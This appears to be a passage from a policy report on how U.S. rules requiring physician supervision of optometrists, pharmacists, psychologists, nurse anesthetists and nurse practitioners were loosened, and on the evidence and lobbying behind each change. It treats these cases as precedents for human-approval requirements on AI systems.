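Optometrists have responded with their own data. Modern Optometry's *Study Highlights Safety of OD-Performed Laser Procedures* describes a count that found only two adverse events in more than 146,000 laser procedures by American optometrists. Supporters can also cite a British study, summarized in Review Education Group's *In UK, SLTs by Optometry as Safe and Effective*, that found similar results for optometrists and ophthalmologists up to 24 months after trabeculoplasty. But British optometrists do this work in hospital eye clinics, where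 they can consult ophthalmologists, while American optometrists often practice alone.

The count of adverse events is less reliable than it appears. The Utah office, which reviewed the evidence for a legislator, requested figures from the optometry boards of nine states where optometrists can perform laser procedures. The boards reported about 195,000 procedures, one negative outcome that involved disciplinary action, and four malpractice claims, only one of which the office could tie to the procedures under review. Kentucky and Oklahoma accounted for about 165,000 of those procedures, and neither state requires optometrists to report procedures or outcomes. Oklahoma previously required reports for five years, but its board could not supply the details. Louisiana requires reports only of "visually significant" complications.

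The best American study of YAG capsulotomy by optometrists gives some idea of what the boards may be missing. Its researchers treated 91 eyes and followed 69 patients for three months. They recorded one adverse event, a pit in an artificial lens that did not affect the patient's vision. One in 69 is about a thousand times the rate in the optometrists' national count. Part of the difference is that few boards would want a report of a harmless pit. But researchers who went looking found something, and the boards mostly wait to be told. (The lead author, an optometrist, also teaches laser courses to other optometrists, as the Utah office points out.)

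The Utah Office of Professional Licensure Review found no randomized trial comparing optometrists with ophthalmologists on any of the three procedures, and no outcome data on iridotomy by optometrists. It thought the state could reasonably allow the other two, either through a trial in a regulatory sandbox or under a law that would expire after about four years unless optometrists' complication rates stayed below a preset limit. These proposals are unusually good because either one would produce the missing evidence. Utah has not authorized optometrists to perform laser procedures.

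The evidence that letting optometrists use lasers improves access is also mixed. Claims from 2016 to 2020 showed no reduction in patients' travel times, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Expanding optometrist scope of practice did not reduce travel times*. Sigaud, in *Testimony on LD 1803*, told Maine legislators that more Medicare patients received YAG procedures in states that let optometrists perform them. The attached paper, which he wrote with Kihwan Bae, offers weaker support. It compared states before and after the change in law and found that optometrists treated about 46 more patients per 100,000 Medicare enrollees, but found no significant change in the total for both professions combined.

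### Pharmacists and the protocol

Organized vaccination by pharmacists began in Washington State, where 50 pharmacists trained in 1994 after the state changed its practice act. The state already let pharmacists manage drugs under agreements with physicians, according to Drug Store News. In 1996 the American Pharmacists Association started a national training certificate, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) endorsed. In October 2009 Maine became the last state to allow pharmacists to vaccinate, according to Pharmacy Times.

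Protocols made this easier for physicians to accept. Under a typical protocol, a physician authorizes a pharmacist in writing to vaccinate anyone who meets set criteria, such as being over 18 and having no history of a severe reaction. The pharmacist checks the criteria and gives the shot, and the physician never meets the patient. The legal authority still comes from a physician, much as it did in *Frank v. South*, but the surgeon in that case had to be in the room, while a physician can sign a protocol months before the shot is given.

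In 2016, according to Drug Topics' *State laws and vaccination services*, 17 states let pharmacists give selected vaccines on their own authority. The other 33 relied on prescriptions, agreements with physicians or other protocols. These requirements differ a lot in practice. If the patient must first get a prescription from a doctor, going to the pharmacy saves very little trouble, since the doctor could have given the shot.

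Every legislature could rely on the same training certificate as evidence that pharmacists were competent to vaccinate. The course teaches basic immunology and the practical and legal aspects of giving vaccines. Because pharmacists could take it without leaving their jobs, the number ready to vaccinate grew quickly. Drug Topics' *Pharmacy vaccination is now legal in 49 states* puts attendance at 60,000 since 1996, and by 2015 an estimated 280,000 pharmacists had a certificate. States also set rules on patients' ages, record-keeping, reporting and malpractice insurance, which LawAtlas' *Pharmacist Vaccination Laws* tracks from 1990 to 2016.

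The public case for letting pharmacists vaccinate rested more on convenience and capacity than on trials. Doctors could not give all the flu shots that people wanted each year, and pharmacies had parking and were open in the evening. Some years after the 2009 flu pandemic, HHS, the federal health department, reported a CDC estimate that about one in five vaccinated adults got the shot at a pharmacy. An internists' organization supported pharmacists as vaccinators, while optometrists and psychologists were unlikely to get similar support from ophthalmologists and psychiatrists.

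State medical associations were less welcoming, and their resistance contributed to age limits on whom pharmacists could vaccinate. In *Pharmacist challenges in providing immunizations*, NFID, a foundation that promotes vaccination, counted 23 states that restricted pharmacists from vaccinating patients aged 14 and under, and 20 that limited vaccination to those over 17. The foundation blamed state medical associations and legislatures. Maryland relaxed its limits in response to the 2009 pandemic, letting pharmacists give flu shots to children as young as nine, and the federal government overrode many state limits during COVID-19.

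Pharmacists then began using protocols for tasks that require more judgment. For hormonal contraceptives, the patient fills in a health questionnaire and the pharmacist usually checks her blood pressure. If she reports certain risks, such as a history of blood clots, the pharmacist refers her to a doctor. In test-and-treat programs, which fewer states allow, the pharmacist runs a rapid test for flu or strep throat and supplies a drug if the result is positive. Physicians had guarded diagnosis more closely than any other task, but in these programs the test kit does most of the diagnosis. The protocol only has to specify what the pharmacist does after each result, and rules for a computer program would be written in roughly the same way.

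### The ten psychologists

Clinical psychologists treat mental illness by talking with patients, and have traditionally had to send them to a physician for drugs. In 1988 Congress told the Defense Department to train some military psychologists to prescribe psychiatric drugs. Senator Daniel Inouye of Hawaii backed the idea, partly because rural parts of his state had too little mental health care.

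The project began in August 1991 with four participants. They spent two years in classes at the military's medical school and a year treating patients in hospital wards and clinics. Later groups did one year of each. Of the thirteen psychologists who entered the project, ten graduated.

The Defense Department program that trained psychologists to prescribe had only ten graduates, but few experiments in scope of practice have had closer scrutiny. The American College of Neuropsychopharmacology's *DoD Prescribing Psychologists* (1998) was the last in a series of outside assessments. *Prescribing Psychologists* (1999), a separate assessment by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programs for Congress, describes interviews with all ten graduates and the psychiatrists who had supervised them. Every supervisor rated the graduate's care as good, and one called it "phenomenal". Neither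 the supervisors nor the college knew of any patient harmed by the prescribing. Seven graduates had become fully independent, meaning that their charts got only the same review as a psychiatrist's.

Some doctors had been skeptical at first. One graduate waited ten months for permission to prescribe. At another hospital, a physician resigned from the committee that granted such permission to protest its decision. One psychiatrist called the American Medical Association to ask whether supervising a psychologist was ethical. Nearly all the physicians GAO interviewed said the graduates' work had changed their minds, and several had begun asking the graduates for advice about drugs.

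This evidence is encouraging but limited. The supervisors' opinions and a sample of charts can reveal a dangerous prescriber, but because the project had no comparison group, they are much weaker evidence of whether patients did as well as they would have under a psychiatrist.

### Why a good evaluation changed so little

Congress used a defense act for fiscal 1996 to end the project, which closed in June 1997, before the favorable reports of 1998 and 1999 came out. The graduates kept their authority to prescribe, but the project trained no one after them.

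The reports found that psychologists could prescribe well, but opponents also asked why anyone needed them to. GAO's *Defense Health Care* (1997) had concluded that the military had more psychiatrists than its readiness requirements called for, and so did not need prescribing psychologists. GAO also noted that the military never had a clear idea of the psychologists' job and kept changing the curriculum. The American Psychiatric Association seized on that report, called the project "a major boondoggle" and pointed out that it had cost about $610,000 per graduate.

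The project looked expensive partly because it was small. GAO later estimated that each graduate would cost the military about 7 percent more than the usual mix of psychologists and psychiatrists, or $9,700 a year. The main reason was the cost of training, which GAO counted as including the outside evaluations and which was divided among only ten people. An earlier contractor, Vector Research, had found the idea cost-effective, in one scenario by assuming six graduates a year, but the project averaged two and a half.

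States could not easily apply the results to civilian practice either, because a civilian bill would usually require something other than two or three years of full-time training at a military medical school. A legislator could accept everything the evaluators wrote about the ten graduates and still doubt a shorter course. New Mexico, a large and mostly rural state with few psychiatrists, passed the first state law letting psychologists prescribe in 2002, and Louisiana followed in 2004. After a ten-year gap, Illinois, Iowa, Idaho, Colorado and Utah passed similar laws between 2014 and 2024.

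### What legislators were shown

Both sides in these fights count training hours. Szmyd's testimony compared a 32-hour laser course with an ophthalmologist's three-year surgical residency. Szmyd also testified that 22 of the country's 24 optometry schools were in states where optometrists could not legally use lasers, so most students practiced on model eyes. That is a serious point, but the residency covers all of eye surgery. According to Stein's paper in the same packet, accreditation rules required a resident to perform only five laser trabeculoplasties. The average resident did 14. A sensible comparison would use the number of supervised procedures each clinician had done and the outcomes, which the Utah office recommended collecting.

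Complaints and malpractice claims are the other commonly cited evidence. Supporters of wider scope often add that insurers have not raised premiums for optometrists who use lasers. All of these figures depend on a patient noticing an injury, blaming the practitioner and acting on it. They would probably reveal a disaster, but not that optometrists' patients lost slightly more sight than ophthalmologists' patients over five years.

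Legislators also want to know what other states have done. In May 2026 Vermont's legislative staff asked the National Conference of State Legislatures about laws similar to the state's laser bill. *Optometrist Scope of Practice* (George, 2026), the memo sent in reply, listed neighboring states' fees, examinations and training hours, and mapped which states allowed which procedures. It included no outcome studies, but the staff had asked about laws. The same legislature also received Barcelow's list of states that allow optometrists to use lasers. The governor signed the bill about six weeks after the memo.

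Cheng, an opponent of expansion, complained in Healio's *Mississippi, Wyoming pass legislation expanding optometric scope of practice* (2021) that optometrists win by building political relationships, and that each new state sets a precedent for the next. The dates partly support the second claim, since four states allowed lasers in the first nineteen years and thirteen in the next nine. Fourteen of the seventeen allowed them after Stein's unfavorable study appeared in a leading journal, so the study did not noticeably slow the spread.

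Some newer laws at least require better records. Kansas optometrists who use lasers must report their procedures every quarter, and their board must publish a summary each year from July 2027, according to CRSToday (2026). Given Oklahoma's experience, it is worth watching whether that requirement lasts once the law gets less attention.

### Why vaccines moved fast and psychiatric drugs did not

The quality of the evidence doesn't explain why authority spread faster in some professions than in others. Prescribing psychologists received very favorable reviews from the psychiatrists who supervised them, yet their authority spread slowest.

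The nature of the task explains more. A physician can write down in advance nearly everything that matters about who should get a flu shot, sign the instructions, and keep nominal control. Nobody can do that for a depressed patient who has already tried two antidepressants and also takes a heart drug. Pharmacists were at first asking only to follow instructions, while psychologists were asking legislators to trust their judgment.

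Doctors' income also mattered. Doctors had more demand for flu shots than they could meet, so they lost little income when others gave some of them. Psychiatrists and ophthalmologists had more to lose, because prescribing is a large part of a psychiatrist's work and lasers are a steady part of an ophthalmologist's. Optometrists faced the same kind of resistance as psychologists, but they had already won the right to use eye drops and prescribe drugs in every state, which gave them decades of lobbying experience and a record they could cite.

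Pharmacists also had a workforce in place, with tens of thousands who could qualify by taking a short course. They and the pharmacy chains had reason to want the law. Psychologists had to train for years to gain a power that most states would not let them use, so few did. That left few prescribing psychologists to lobby for the next law, and few patients who would miss them if it failed.

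## 1997 to 2026: Medicare's rule that a physician supervise nurse anesthetists

Nurse anesthetists had given anesthetics since the nineteenth century, and the early court cases had allowed it as long as a surgeon directed them. By the 1990s they wanted to do the same work without supervision. One obstacle was a federal Medicare rule that required any participating hospital offering anesthesia to have a physician supervise its nurse anesthetists, even for patients not on Medicare.

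The supervisor could be the operating surgeon or an anesthesiologist (a physician who specializes in anesthesia). In many rural hospitals it had to be the surgeon, because no anesthesiologist worked there. The attempt to drop this rule is the closest human precedent for repealing a human-in-the-loop requirement. It concerned one rule and one task, and the most important outcome, death, is easy to record.

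### Repeal, withdrawal and compromise

In 1992 the Health Care Financing Administration, which then ran Medicare, decided to keep the supervision rule because anesthesia was risky and there were no definitive studies. In December 1997 it proposed to drop the rule and let states decide by law who could give anesthetics and under what supervision. The proposal was part of a general rewrite of Medicare's hospital standards, in which the agency planned to keep required procedures only if evidence showed that they helped patients. The agency received about 20,000 comments on supervision. Most physicians objected to the proposal, while nurse anesthetists, rural representatives and the American Hospital Association supported it.

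The agency published the final rule on January 18, 2001, two days before George W. Bush became president. Several commenters had asked what had changed since 1992. In *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2001), the Health Care Financing Administration replied that there were still "no definitive studies one way or the other". But the agency no longer thought that Medicare should override state licensing laws. By then, nurse anesthetists were the only professionals whom Medicare paid directly but still required a physician to supervise.

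The agency made opposite decisions despite the same lack of evidence. In 1992 it kept the supervision rule because nobody had proved that unsupervised care was safe, and by 2001 it had decided to repeal the rule for lack of proof that supervision helped. The state of the research would not have been enough to predict the repeal.

The rule never took effect. The new administration delayed it by 60 days in March and by another 180 in May. AORN's *HHS Restores Physician Supervision Rule for CRNAs*, a trade report for operating-room nurses, described the delay as a victory for anesthesiologists, who had lobbied for it. The agency, by then renamed the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), gave a better reason for the delay. Some states might have written their own laws assuming that Medicare would keep requiring supervision. In those states, repeal would remove a safeguard that no one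 there had decided to remove.

CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2001), published that November, replaced the January rule with a compromise. Supervision remains the default, but a governor can opt the state out by sending CMS a letter. The governor must attest that they have consulted the state's boards of medicine and nursing, that opting out serves the state's citizens, and that it is consistent with state law. The boards cannot veto the decision. CMS accepts the letter "on face value", and the governor can withdraw the opt-out at any time.

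The condition about state law is vague. Anesthesiologists told CMS that only New Hampshire let nurse anesthetists practice without physician supervision. The nurse anesthetists' association (AANA) counted 39 states whose scope-of-practice rules didn't require supervision, and a 1998 article in JAMA reported that 18 states allowed independent practice. CMS left each governor to interpret the state's law.

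### The opt-outs

AANA's *Fact Sheet Concerning State Opt-Outs And November 13, 2001 CMS Rule* (2026) lists 27 states and Guam.

| Year | Opted out |
|---|---|
| 2001 | Iowa |
| 2002 | Nebraska, Idaho, Minnesota, New Hampshire, New Mexico |
| 2003 | Kansas, North Dakota, Washington, Alaska, Oregon |
| 2004 | Montana |
| 2005 | South Dakota, Wisconsin |
| 2009 | California |
| 2010 | Colorado (some rural hospitals; the whole state from 2023) |
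| 2012 | Kentucky |
| 2016 | Guam |
| 2020 | Arizona, Oklahoma |
| 2022 | Utah (some rural hospitals), Michigan, Arkansas |
| 2023 | Wyoming (small hospitals), Delaware |
| 2024 | Massachusetts |
| 2026 | Vermont, Ohio |

Fourteen states, most of them rural, opted out of the supervision rule in under four years. Only three more opted out in the next fourteen years, followed by ten between 2020 and 2026. Washington, DC, seems to have opted out in September 2026. AANA's *Washington DC Removes Barriers to Timely Surgical Care, Helps Ensure Safe Access* (2026) praises the mayor for removing "antiquated barriers" to nurse anesthetists' care.

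Opt-outs have lasted, even though a governor can end one with a single letter. The only reversal on AANA's list is Montana's, where a new governor withdrew the opt-out in May 2005 and restored it in June. Opponents have found it easier to stop a governor from opting out in the first place. Mississippi's governor declined to opt out in 2019 after medical societies lobbied him, and he quoted the American Medical Association's letter when he declined, according to the AMA's *State Advocacy Update* (2019).

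According to the Ohio Board of Pharmacy, a state law that took effect in June 2026 replaced supervision of nurse anesthetists with "collaboration" with a physician, dentist or podiatrist. Ohio's governor opted out of the federal rule the next month. AANA still wants CMS to repeal that rule outright and has asked the health department to do so as part of a deregulation drive.

### Why nobody could prove equivalence

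Deaths from anesthesia have become so rare that they are very hard to study. The January 2001 rule cited an estimate of one death per 200,000 to 300,000 anesthetics, down from one per 5,000 in the early 1980s.

Suppose, more cautiously, that one patient in 100,000 dies from anesthesia under supervision, and that removing supervision would double the rate. A study with equal groups needs roughly this many patients in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level:

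n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)² = 7.84 × 0.00003 / 0.00001² ≈ 2.35 million

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent chance. The study would need about 4.7 million patients in total, with about 24 deaths expected in one group and 47 in the other. If the lower rate were one death in 250,000 and the other were still double that, the study would need nearly 12 million patients.

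Smaller differences are hopeless. Detecting a 10 percent increase from one in 100,000 would take about 165 million patients in each group, and American nurse anesthetists give only about 30 million anesthetics a year. One of the larger American studies, which *Assessing the impact of anaesthetic and surgical task-shifting globally* summarizes, covered 1,141,641 obstetric procedures in 369 hospitals. That is too few to detect even a doubling. (Claims about driverless cars that rest on miles driven run into the same arithmetic.)

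The Health Care Financing Administration considered doing its own study but decided it was not feasible. Deaths were too rare, and the agency said there were no unsupervised cases to count because the rule covered every patient in a participating hospital. This was a slight exaggeration, since the agency mentioned in the same document that nurse anesthetists had some independence in military hospitals. It also rejected a randomized trial, which would have required waiving state laws and taking away patients' choice of anesthetist. Waiting for proof of equivalence would have meant keeping the rule indefinitely, so the agency had to decide without that proof.

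### The rival studies

Supporters of supervision most prominently cite *Anesthesiologist Direction and Patient Outcomes* (2000), by Jeffrey Silber and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. They used insurance claims to compare operations in which an anesthesiologist gave or directed the anesthetic with operations in which another physician filled that role. After they controlled for 106 indicators, the odds of death within 30 days of admission were 8 percent higher without an anesthesiologist, or about 2.5 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Among patients who had a complication, there were 6.9 extra deaths per 1,000. AAOMS (2026), the oral surgeons' association, still cited that last figure in a letter to Washington's mayor. The American Medical Association, the anesthesiologists' society and nine other groups also signed the letter.

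The Health Care Financing Administration raised strong objections to Silber's study. Both groups included nurses working under a physician, so the study could not show what happens without one. If anything, it supported a stricter rule requiring an anesthesiologist to be involved in every case, which many rural hospitals could not have met. The claims data also did not record why a patient died.

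The agency's last argument was much weaker. It applied Silber's 8 percent to the rate of deaths caused by anesthesia and got about three or four extra deaths per 10 million patients, instead of 2.5 per 1,000. But Silber's higher figure was for patients who already had a complication, and an anesthesiologist might save some of them even when anesthesia hadn't caused the complication. The agency assumed that anesthesiologists can prevent only the deaths that anesthesia causes, which was much of what the two sides disagreed about.

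The choice of outcome also affects how many patients a study needs. Around 3 percent of older surgical inpatients died in hospital in these years, so a study could detect 2.5 extra deaths per 1,000 with fewer than 100,000 patients in each group. It is harder to show that the anesthesiologist made the difference, because hospitals with anesthesiologists tend to be larger and better equipped, and claims data capture that poorly.

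In November 2001, CMS promised that a federal research agency would compare outcomes in opt-out states with those elsewhere. As of July 2026, AANA knew of no sign that the study had begun. AANA paid for such a study itself, *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision By Physicians* (Dulisse and Cromwell, 2010), which compared hospital deaths and seven kinds of complication in a 5 percent sample of Medicare claims from 1999 to 2005. Dulisse and Cromwell took full responsibility for the analysis, though MOANA, a state nurse anesthetists' group, credits AANA in its *Issue Brief* (2020) with having "secured publication".

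The study covered 481,440 hospital stays, 68,744 of them in the 14 states that had opted out by 2005. Death rates in those states did not change significantly after they opted out. Patients there whose nurses worked without an anesthesiologist had 0.65 times the odds of death before the opt-out, and 0.69 times after it, compared with patients of anesthesiologists working alone in the other states. The nurses' complication rates also hardly changed.

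These odds do not show that nurses are safer than anesthesiologists. Anesthesiologists working alone took more complex cases, which scored about 8.3 on a standard scale, compared with 7.2 for the nurses' cases, and each extra point was associated with a 7 percent higher risk of death. The researchers adjusted for complexity, but opt-out states had lower death rates even before they opted out, so they differed from other states in some other way.

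The relevant sample is also smaller than it looks, because only about 27,000 of the stays came after a state had opted out, and nurses worked without an anesthesiologist in roughly 6,000 of those. At a rate of one death in 100,000, anesthesia would cause fewer than one death, on average, in 27,000 stays. Older patients run a higher risk, but even at ten times that rate, anesthesia would account for about three of the several hundred deaths from all causes.

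Billing records also don't show whether a surgeon supervised the nurse, a gap that matters more for this question. Dulisse and Cromwell counted a nurse as working solo if no anesthesiologist had sent a bill, but the surgeon may still have been supervising, as Medicare required in states that had not opted out. Nor do the records show whether a surgeon watched closely or supervised only on paper. The researchers also had to drop patients with more than one hospital stay in the same quarter, which may have removed some who came back with complications.

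Independent reviews have not settled the question. *Modelling the economic constraints and consequences of anaesthesia associate expansion*, a British review, describes the American studies as contradictory and the true effect as almost impossible to establish. A 2014 Cochrane review likewise found too little evidence to say whether nurses and physicians differed in the quality of their anesthesia care.

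### What opting out changed

Opting out seems to have changed little in the operating room. Dulisse and Cromwell found that the share of operations in which nurses worked without an anesthesiologist rose from 17.6 to 22.5 percent in opt-out states and by about as much, from 7 to 12 percent, in the other states. In 2005, an anesthesiologist still took part in more than three-quarters of operations in opt-out states. If the opt-out did not change who gave anesthetics, steady death rates suggest that the policy did no detectable harm, but they are much weaker evidence for the title's claim about nurses working without supervision.

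Most governors who opted out had hoped to improve access to surgery. Schneider, Ohsfeldt and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the impact of state "opt-out" policy on access to and costs*, compared hospitals in opt-out and other states from 1998 to 2011. Opting out was associated with about 40 more inpatient operations per hospital each year, or 1.8 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two earlier studies also found no significant effect on access. One of Schneider's co-authors worked for the anesthesiologists' society and had helped write both earlier studies, but Dulisse and Cromwell's figures, which the nurse anesthetists' side paid for, are consistent with these findings.

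Schneider's team also found that the average surgical stay cost about 8.7 percent more after a state opted out. They suggested that nurses might take longer or have more complications, but their data did not show who gave the anesthetic. The increase was also significant in California and Colorado but not in the states that opted out earlier. Opting out barely changed who was in the room, so it is unlikely to have raised the cost of a whole hospital stay that much. Something else was probably raising costs in those two states.

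Hospitals had several reasons to carry on as before. The federal rule lets them set stricter standards than the state does, and many already had teams of anesthesiologists and nurses that worked well enough. According to the AAOMS letter, Medicare generally pays the same total for an anesthetic whether or not an anesthesiologist takes part, so switching generally saved it no money. In rural hospitals the surgeon had already been the only supervisor, so the opt-out mostly removed a formality. Hospitals might continue to have a physician approve an AI system's decisions for similar reasons after the law stops requiring it.

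State law can also keep a physician involved. California opted out in 2009, and the state's association of nurse anesthetists took this to support independent practice. In 2024 the state health department told hospitals that nurse anesthetists still need an order from a physician, dentist or podiatrist, according to JD Supra. Inspectors cited two hospitals that year for letting nurse anesthetists diagnose and prescribe on their own authority. The findings quoted by opponents of opting out concern what the nurses had authority to do, not injuries to patients, though the opponents present these cases as evidence of danger.

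## 2010 to 2019: lobbying, competition law and the spread of nurse practitioner independence

Nurse practitioners had to win independence state by state because there was no single federal rule to repeal. By 2012 they had won it mostly in states with small populations. *Accept No Substitute* (Isaacs and Jellinek, 2012), a report for a nonprofit that supports practicing doctors, used a nursing journal's grades to count 15 states that gave patients unrestricted access to nurse practitioners, but those states had only 14 percent of the country's nurse practitioners. The pace then picked up. *Occupational Licensing and the Healthcare Labor Market* (Dillender, Lo Sasso and colleagues, 2022) counts nine states that ended physician oversight between 2013 and 2017.

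### Why the laws changed when they did

In 2010 the Institute of Medicine, an expert body that advises on health policy, published *The Future of Nursing* with the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity. According to *Barriers to Practice and the Impact on Health Care*, the first of the report's four main messages was that nurses should practice to the full extent of their education. The nurses' side already had evidence from trials, and the report added an endorsement from a respected body outside nursing, which legislators and federal agencies could cite.

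The foundation and AARP, the lobby for older Americans, also created an advocacy organization to promote the report's recommendations. Its training slides, Campaign for Action (2017), told supporters to "use evidence as a tactic".

Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010, and millions of newly insured people would soon be looking for a doctor. One physician predicted to Isaacs and Jellinek that "legislators will want to do something" about the shortage. The shortage helps explain why so many states gave nurse practitioners more independence in the 2010s, but not which states did. Taynin Kopanos, who ran state government affairs for the nurse practitioners' association (AANP), described the southeastern states as short of primary care and among the least healthy in the country. But bills there kept failing against physician opposition, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation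 with Taynin Kopanos, June 30, 2015* (2015).

### The physicians' case and the nurses' case

The American Medical Association (AMA) and its allies base their case on physicians' longer training. Physicians have at least 10,000 hours of it, according to the Cato Institute's *Closing Primary Care Gap*. A nurse practitioner may graduate with as little as a tenth of a doctor's clinical hours, according to a news story republished by Word & Brown, a health insurance agency. The AMA side argues that the extra hours matter most when a common complaint has an uncommon cause, because a clinician who has never seen the disease may not think of it. Physicians therefore want nurse practitioners to work in physician-led teams. Isaacs and Jellinek warned that without a primary care physician at the center, patients would get "rudderless" care that was more fragmented, with higher costs and worse results.

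The concern about rare diseases is reasonable, and the early trials were too small and short to dispel it. But training hours don't measure the quality of care, and they leave out the years that many nurse practitioners spent as registered nurses. Isaacs and Jellinek listed "the lack of hard evidence" that physicians give better care among the forces working against their own side. They did find a somewhat higher rate of disciplinary and similar reports against nurse practitioners in the least restrictive states, but could not tell whether better access or lower costs made up for it.

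Nurses and economists argue against supervision requirements on grounds of access, price and competition. They say these rules mean paying two professionals for work that one could do, and let physicians decide whether a competitor may open a clinic and on what terms. In a Brookings paper (2018), the economists Adams and Markowitz treated such rules as anticompetitive barriers in the United States, which already gets far less health for its money than other countries do.

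Both arguments can be partly right, because a supervision rule can protect a few patients with rare diseases while keeping many others from seeing any clinician. Much depends on whether supervision gives the patient the benefit of a physician's training.

### What the supervisors did

The best survey on this question comes from the nursing boards' national council, which favors independence. *The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements*, by Martin and Alexander, reports answers collected in fall 2017 from 8,701 nurse practitioners and other advanced practice nurses in 29 states that restricted at least one of these professions.

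Only half of the nurse practitioners met their supervising physician in person at least once a month, and 61.5 percent were in touch that often by phone, text or email. About 57 percent said the physician reviewed their patients' records. Yet 94 percent had discussed at least one case with a member of their physician team in the past month, and 79 percent had referred a patient to one. They often seem to have consulted doctors because a case called for it, not because the agreement set a schedule. Many would presumably keep asking for advice if the law no longer required an agreement.

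One in five said that they or their employer had to pay a physician to set up or keep the agreement. Fees were much more common where no physician worked nearby:

| Where the nurse worked | Share reporting a fee |
|---|---|
| Private practice run by a physician | 10 percent |
| Hospital or large health system | 18 percent |
| Self-employed | 39 percent |
| Private practice run by advanced practice nurses | 54 percent |

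Only about 4 percent of the nurses who answered paid out of their own pockets to keep the agreement, typically $500 a month. One paid $4,167 a month, which matches the $50,000 a year in the survey's abstract, but that amount is very unusual. New nurses were about as likely to face a fee as experienced ones. If the money mainly bought a physician's time, new nurses should have paid more often because they needed more of that time.

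Some agreements did not require the physician to do anything. The dissertation *Exploring Collaborative Practice Agreements Between Nurse Practitioners And Physicians* found that 24 percent of nurse practitioners in Florida reported an agreement with no terms for physician collaboration. Ten percent paid the physician, and payment was associated with having no such terms. Nurses who paid under these agreements seem to have been paying only for the physician's signature.

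All of this evidence comes from nurses, many of whom resent the agreements. In *Frustrated in Ohio*, a survey of 262 advanced practice nurses, more respondents named the state's collaboration law as a frustration than named the coronavirus. Martin and Alexander did not survey physicians, and nobody counted how many errors the chart reviews caught. Under the same laws, physicians probably did some real supervision in many clinics and almost none in others. An AI company could comply just as cheaply with a law that required a named physician but did not say what the physician had to do.

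### What money bought

Explaining medical societies' victories, one executive told Isaacs and Jellinek, "From sheer political muscle, we've been able to hold back the tide." The AMA coordinated state campaigns through its Scope of Practice Partnership and produced reports on ten rival professions. *A 10-year comparative analysis of medical and surgical specialty lobbying by physician* reports that the AMA spent about $21 million on lobbying in 2023, but that figure covers all the issues the association lobbied on.

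In *The Demand for Healthcare Regulation* (2015), McMichael, a law professor, compared health care groups' political spending in state elections with those states' laws on nurse practitioners and physician assistants. States were more likely to keep their restrictions where physician groups spent more, and more likely to loosen them where hospital groups spent more. Spending by nurses' groups had a smaller effect, and spending by groups that included physician assistants had almost none.

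McMichael reads this as support for the investment theory of political spending, which holds that donors give because they expect favorable policy in return. The pattern fits, but the donations were not random. Groups may give to legislators who already agree with them, which would make donations look more effective than they are, or give most when they are about to lose, which would make donations look less effective. Donations are also only part of lobbying. In 2015 AANP gave nothing to state legislators through a political action committee, but it advertised in all fifty states.

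The finding about hospitals is the most useful for a forecast. Hospitals employ nurse practitioners and save money when the law stops requiring physicians to supervise them. When one medical society asked its state hospital association for help against podiatrists, the association replied, "We employ podiatrists." But Kopanos told Open Philanthropy that while rural hospitals increasingly supported the nurses in public, larger urban ones stayed neutral to keep on good terms with both professions. Other potential allies kept quiet because they feared losing physicians' referrals. A hospital that pays doctors to approve an AI system's routine decisions will have a similar reason to want the law changed, and perhaps a similar reason not to campaign for the change openly.

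Isaacs and Jellinek expected scope of practice to matter less to medical societies as more doctors took salaried jobs, since a salaried doctor loses little when a nurse opens a clinic nearby.

### Competition law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal competition law, cannot rewrite a state's practice act, but its staff can write to legislators. In March 2014 the agency published a policy paper on advanced practice nurses that drew heavily on the Institute of Medicine's report. *FTC releases policy paper on APRNs as US Supreme Court agrees* (2014), from the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), called the agency's involvement in state law a growing concern. The society had already objected to the staff's letters at a meeting with the agency.

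In a letter about a West Virginia bill, FTC staff urged the legislature to avoid restrictions not "narrowly tailored to address well-founded patient safety concerns". This reversed the burden of proof that Medicare had applied to nurse anesthetists in 1992. Under the FTC's test, supporters of supervision had to name a specific danger and explain how the rule would reduce it. The advice was not binding, and many legislators ignored it.

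The Supreme Court went further in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), a case about teeth whitening. The board, most of whose members were practicing dentists, had told non-dentists to stop offering the service. The FTC treated this as dentists shutting out competitors, while the board argued that it was an arm of the state and so immune from antitrust law. The Court ruled, with three justices dissenting, that a board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates has that immunity only if the state actively supervises it.

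Fraser's *Opinion analysis* explains that the ruling applies to boards and that legislatures remain free to pass laws that restrict competition. A medical board run by practicing doctors now takes a legal risk if it interprets a vague statute broadly to stop nurses from doing something. But if the statute requires a collaborative agreement, the ruling does not exempt nurses from it. The ruling therefore can't explain why legislatures granted full practice authority, though it may have moved more disputes into the legislature. Likewise, a board of physicians that banned an AI prescribing program on its own initiative could face an antitrust case, while a legislature that passed the same ban would not.

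### The Veterans Affairs rule

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national hospital system, could bypass the states. In May 2016, its *Advanced Practice Registered Nurses* (2016) proposed full practice authority for four kinds of VA nurses: nurse practitioners, clinical nurse specialists, nurse-midwives and nurse anesthetists. The American Hospital Association backed all four, according to its *VA grants full practice authority certain advanced practice nurses* (2016).

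The department received 223,296 comments. Nearly half, 104,256, opposed independence for nurse anesthetists, and the anesthesiologists' society had set up a website that supplied the wording. Another 9,613 specifically supported the nurse anesthetists. The final rule, in the Federal Register (2016), gave authority to the other three kinds of nurses but not to nurse anesthetists. It overrode state supervision requirements inside the VA but left state limits on controlled drugs in place.

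The VA dismissed the form letters as "akin to votes in a ballot box", writing that an agency may not decide by counting comments. It agreed with supporters that nurse anesthetists were safe and able to practice fully, but said it excluded them because it had no shortage of anesthesiologists serious enough to limit access to care. Yet in interviews for an outside assessment of the VA, hospital chiefs of staff made 14 comments about a lack of anesthesia support, which in some cases delayed heart surgery and colonoscopies. The VA acknowledged difficulty hiring anesthesia staff but thought the situation was improving.

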